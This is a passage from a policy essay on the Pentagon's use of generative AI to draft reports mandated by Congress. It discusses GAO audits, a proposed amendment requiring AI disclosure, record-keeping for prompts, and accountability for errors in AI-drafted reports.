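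The survey provides very little information about mandated reports. It closed almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, and it covered projects such as target recognition and surveillance processing. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten components as the five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. None was in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Glassman's team works.

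The CDAO, which runs GenAI.mil, also leads the department's work on Responsible AI. In 2023 the department authorized ten posts for that work, including one for an AI ethicist. GAO found that the CDAO had filled three by February 2026 and that CDAO officials doubted they would fill the rest during a restructuring. GenAI.mil had more than a million users by then. Czyz told NPR that three was a very small number for such a large, department-wide responsibility.

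The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to competing work, including a toolkit meant to help offices apply the department's rules on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council might have helped with. The council has met since then, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

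The restructuring followed an August 2025 change that had the CDAO report to Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, instead of the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The change may make it quicker to fix faults in GenAI.mil, but it also means that the department's leaders would hear about problems with the site's accuracy through Michael, who has promoted it on stage.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that it had acted on neither by October 22, though that was only eight days after publication. The department has had longer to act on an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. It partly agreed, sent a plan in August 2024, and had given GAO nothing further by September 2025. In the October study, GAO suggested that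 Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

The other study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including four by the Department of Defense. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, although White House guidance directs agencies to share such knowledge through a common website. Officials explained that their agencies' policies did not require them to collect lessons. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

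This study does not seem to have covered AI-written reports either. The contracts in its sample dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before GenAI.mil existed. Its main finding could still matter for them. GAO gives testing requirements as an example of a contract term that agencies could learn about from one another. The department could require a drafting tool's vendor to measure how often drafts contain statements that the supplied files don't support. An office that found such a term useless should have a way to tell the next buyer.

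Outsiders have few other ways to find out what the department does with AI. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt. As a result, when GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies in 2025, it had inventories from only 11.

GAO could audit AI-written reports if Congress asked. It has examined nine reports to Congress to check whether staff could produce records supporting the cost estimates on the covers. If it had nine AI-drafted reports and the files used to write them, it could trace each figure to its source. But it would first need to know which reports were drafted with AI, and no public rule requires the department to disclose this.

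### The Jacobs amendment

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed a disclosure rule in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a one-sentence addition to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. Whenever the Secretary of Defense or any other department official gives Congress or one of its committees a report or briefing, the official would have to include a disclosure of whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it and, if so, how.

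The amendment is stamped June 18, 2026, six days after Michael spoke at the Hudson Institute. Its text does not mention him or GenAI.mil. The date is weak evidence of a connection because June 18 was probably the deadline. Many other amendments to the bill have the same date, and the House Rules Committee marked amendments from June 22 onward as late.

The wording covers reports required by statute, reports requested by a committee, and reports nobody asked for. It also covers briefings, which the department counts among its reporting requirements but which leave less of a paper trail. Even a team that used no AI would have to say so. Otherwise, a committee aide who saw no notice couldn't tell whether the team had written the report without AI or had forgotten the rule.

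| Situation | Would the official have to disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Gemini drafts a yearly report from the office's files | Yes |
| Staff write the report without AI | Yes, by stating that they used none |
| A chatbot suggests the talking points for an oral briefing | Yes |
| A contractor uses its own AI tool to write an appendix | Probably, since the text doesn't limit who used the AI |
| A word processor's AI feature rewrites three sentences | Unclear, since the text doesn't define generative AI |
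| An official answers one member's question by email | Probably not, unless the email counts as a report to Congress |

The missing definition would cause the most trouble in everyday work. Ordinary office software now includes AI features, and an analyst may not know which are generative. A cautious office would disclose every use of AI, including help with grammar. Another might decide that a tool for searching policy documents didn't count, even if it had produced the report's summary of the law.

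The phrase "how it was used" is also broad. For the invented fire truck report, the office could write that it used generative AI to assist with drafting. It could instead write that Gemini drafted the text from the services' three spreadsheets, that an analyst compared every figure with those files, and that nobody had confirmed the reason for the rise in broken trucks. Either statement would apparently satisfy the amendment, but the first would be almost useless to a committee aide, while the second would show the aide what to ask about.

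Jacobs did not include a requirement to verify AI-written text. An office could comply by disclosing that a model wrote the whole report and that no one had checked it. The department's own instruction for press offices is stricter on this point, requiring the notice on an AI-written news release to confirm that staff reviewed it.

There is no penalty either, but Congress rarely attaches one to a single reporting duty. It usually relies instead on hearings, its control of the budget, and officials' wish to stay on good terms with the committees. Those methods work when a disclosure is missing, which anyone can see, but a false or vague disclosure is harder to catch unless the office kept its prompts.

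The Lobby News' bill-tracker page *H.R. 6571* (2025) describes a broader bill, already before the House, that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Its sponsors introduced it in December 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform the same day. The tracker shows no later action. Many mandated reports are never published, so the bill would not have covered everything the amendment did.

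### What became of the amendment

The House Rules Committee chooses which amendments to the NDAA the House may debate on the floor. Under its July rule for the bill, H.R. 8800, members could offer only the amendments printed in the committee's report.

The Jacobs disclosure amendment seems not to have been among them. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor debate from the majority party's floor staff, lists most of the amendments alphabetically by sponsor. The only entry under Jacobs there is No. 169, which requires quarterly reporting from the National Security Capital Forum. The House adopted it by voice vote as part of a package, adding a new report to the department's list.

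The committee probably had no strong view about disclosure. It numbered more than 1,300 proposed amendments, and only somewhat more than 260, about one in five, made the floor list. Several of those concern AI, including one that directs the department to use AI in auditing its own financial statements and another that requires it to publish unclassified summaries of a twice-yearly report on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

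After losing in the House, a disclosure requirement could still enter the NDAA through the Senate's own version, S. 4784 this year, or through the single text the two chambers then agree on. It is unclear whether one has.

### Whether disclosure would help

People can check a report more efficiently if they know how it was produced. If a model wrote the explanations but the figures came straight from a database, an aide with one free hour should spend it checking the explanations. Disclosure also gives committees a reason to ask questions early, which the Australian government did not have with Deloitte's report.

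A bare label would lose much of its value as AI use spreads. If ten of 100 reports carry the label, an aide who checks only those ten saves 90 percent of the work, but if 90 carry it, the aide saves only 10 percent. About half of the department's workforce has already used GenAI.mil, and employees who write long documents are presumably among the more frequent users. Within a year or two, the label could be as routine as the confidentiality notice at the bottom of an email.

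Congress could ask for detail, which the amendment's "how" at least allows, but detail takes time to collect. A report may contain paragraphs from six offices, and the lead office would have to ask each of them what tools it had used. At half an hour per office, that adds three hours, which is little for a report that takes 200 hours but a lot for one that takes five. Writers might also keep the disclosure vague if they expect a committee to distrust anything labeled "AI". Requiring a statement in every report would reduce that temptation a little, since no report would stand out for having one.

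A label for AI also misses mistakes that people make without it. If an analyst copies last year's $38 million for overdue repairs into this year's report by hand, the Pentagon will truthfully disclose that no one used AI. Readers most need to know whether someone compared the figures with current records. A rule could require every report to state whether someone did, however the report was drafted. That rule would be more useful than the Jacobs text and would not need to define generative AI.

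### Faster reports or fewer reports

The best argument for AI drafting is that short-staffed teams like Glassman's might otherwise deliver their reports late or not at all. A report that arrives after the committees have written the year's defense bill can't influence that bill. A committee would probably accept plain prose and the occasional awkward sentence to get a table of fire trucks in March instead of September.

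Quick drafting could hide how little work went into the analysis. An overworked office used to send a short, dull report, and its length was a clue to how little work had been done. A language model can turn three spreadsheets into 20 confidently worded pages on the causes of poor maintenance, even if nobody has called a repair shop. Officials padded their reports long before they had chatbots, but the effort involved limited how much they added.

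Cheaper drafting could also increase the number of reports. The amendment packages that the House adopted by voice vote include more than 50 amendments that would require a new report, briefing or plan, on subjects including copper, insect repellent and the Navy's switch to LED lighting (House Republican Cloakroom). Each may be reasonable by itself, and the final law may drop some of them. If the cost estimates on report covers were $400 instead of $16,000, they would discourage few such requests.

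Congress could abolish reports that hardly anyone reads, which would save far more time than drafting them with AI. In the earlier example of a 200-hour report, AI drafting saved 78 hours, while abolishing the report would save all 200. Abolishing four of ten such reports and writing the other six by hand would save 800 hours, compared with 780 for drafting all ten with AI.

Congress has repealed reporting requirements in bulk before. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended some by name and set a long list of others to expire after four years unless they were exempt. Pentagon guidance tells offices that want a repeal to base their case on efficiency or manpower. Michael's figures would undermine that case, because an office cannot easily call a report a burden when the department's chief technology officer has said it takes an afternoon.

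Repealing a reporting requirement can also cause problems, partly because it is hard to know in advance which reports someone will need. An account of toxic exposure at an air base may have two readers in Congress for years and then become the basis for a law on veterans' health care. An official may hold back from an action to avoid having to notify Congress of it, even if nobody there would read the notification. And a report with few readers can still matter if one of them is the aide who drafts the relevant part of the NDAA.

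Writing a report can also be useful to the people who write it. The analyst who types the Navy's numbers into a table may see the note about overseas stations, call one of them, and learn that half of its trucks have no drivers. This is a form of oversight that works even if no one in Congress reads the report. If a model produces the table in seconds, the analyst has no occasion to make that call. This may be the most serious objection to automatic drafting, because even a perfectly accurate summary of the files would include only what the department already knew.

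How much is lost depends on how people worked before. Someone who updated a yearly report by changing the dates and a few totals wasn't examining anything, so nothing is lost by giving that work to a model. If the time saved goes into visiting the stations, oversight improves. It seems at least as likely that the office will get other work, especially if it has just lost staff. A manager could prevent this by deciding beforehand what the team must find out for itself, such as why more trucks are out of service, and letting the model write up the rest.

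### Reading reports with AI

Committee staff can use the same kind of software to read the reports. GAO is already piloting AI tools to detect patterns it had not previously found in data, and it lists inaccurate results as one of the risks (GAO 2026).

Congressional aides could use AI to make the reports more useful. An aide could give a model the text of the requirement and the finished report, and ask which questions the department had not answered. In the fire truck example, that would quickly show that the section on repair times was missing. The aide could also have the model compare five editions of the report and look for figures that never change. Few aides have time to do either check by hand, but they could easily confirm the results in the reports themselves.

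Summaries are riskier. If 2 percent of the statements in a report are wrong, and the aide's model gets another 1 percent wrong while condensing it, about 3 percent of the statements in the summary will be wrong:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03

The calculation assumes that the summary picks statements at random. The bigger problem is that the aide would be two steps away from the spreadsheets and wouldn't know which step had introduced an error.

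It is also strange to pass on information by having one model expand a table into 20 pages and another shrink them to a paragraph. For reports that are mostly numbers, the committee might do better to ask for the table, the notes that explain it and the name of someone to call. That would take less time to prepare than an AI-written report and be easier to check.

### Who answers for a false statement

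The official who signs a mandated report remains responsible for it even when a model wrote the draft, but legal responsibility is narrower. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the main federal law on false statements, covers documents that a law requires someone to submit to Congress, but only if the person acted knowingly and willfully.

An analyst who overlooks a parts shortage invented by AI has been careless rather than dishonest, and the official who signs the report knows even less about where the claim came from. In most cases, the worst consequences would be a correction and an uncomfortable hearing.

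That was also true of careless errors before AI, but an investigator could usually find the person who had written a sentence and ask where it came from. A writer who used AI to draft the report may not know. The best evidence would be the prompts, the uploaded files and the versions of the draft, if someone kept them.

In October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about keeping such records at the White House, after reports that he had spent hours consulting the chatbot Grok in the Oval Office. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on how the White House preserves what people type into AI systems and what comes back. They argued that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers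 both the prompts and the responses. They also cited the two reported military failures that three senators had asked inspectors general to investigate.

Guidance from the National Archives applies to the Pentagon, though the Presidential Records Act does not. As Wilkinson explains, agencies should keep a record of AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions or official business. Each agency decides which uses are personal convenience and which create a federal record. Tidying up an email to a colleague could count as either. Drafting a report that the law requires is plainly official business, so the whole department, not just the Army, ought to keep the prompts.

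Records would also help enforce a disclosure requirement. If an office declares that it used Gemini only to improve the wording, an inspector with the prompts could check that in a few minutes.

### Asking questions of the Pentagon

All of this depends on relations between the Pentagon and Congress, which were poor well before the idea of five-hour reports came up. For example, Hegseth requires staff to get permission before dealing with members of Congress, which makes errors in a written report harder to fix.

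An aide who doubts a figure can normally call the office that produced it. If the analyst there needs permission to reply, the aide may have only the report to go on, and the analyst may have relied on an AI model to write it. The department therefore needs to write its reports more carefully when it talks less to Congress.

Hegseth has publicly argued for speed. In a January speech at SpaceX, he complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (NPR). He was talking about military AI in a race with rivals, where the argument has some force. It is much weaker for a yearly report on fire trucks, because no rival gains if the analyst takes another day to check the totals.

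His AI strategy from the same month directs the department to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect its mission (GAO). Staff hours and corrected errors per report would be simple metrics, and Legislative Affairs could share them with the committees without a new law.

Most of the lawmakers who pressed the administration about AI errors and records in 2026 were Democrats. As the minority in both chambers, they could write letters but generally couldn't compel an answer. An audit may be easier to get. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, jointly requested GAO's study of AI purchases, and the department has to respond to GAO whichever party is asking.
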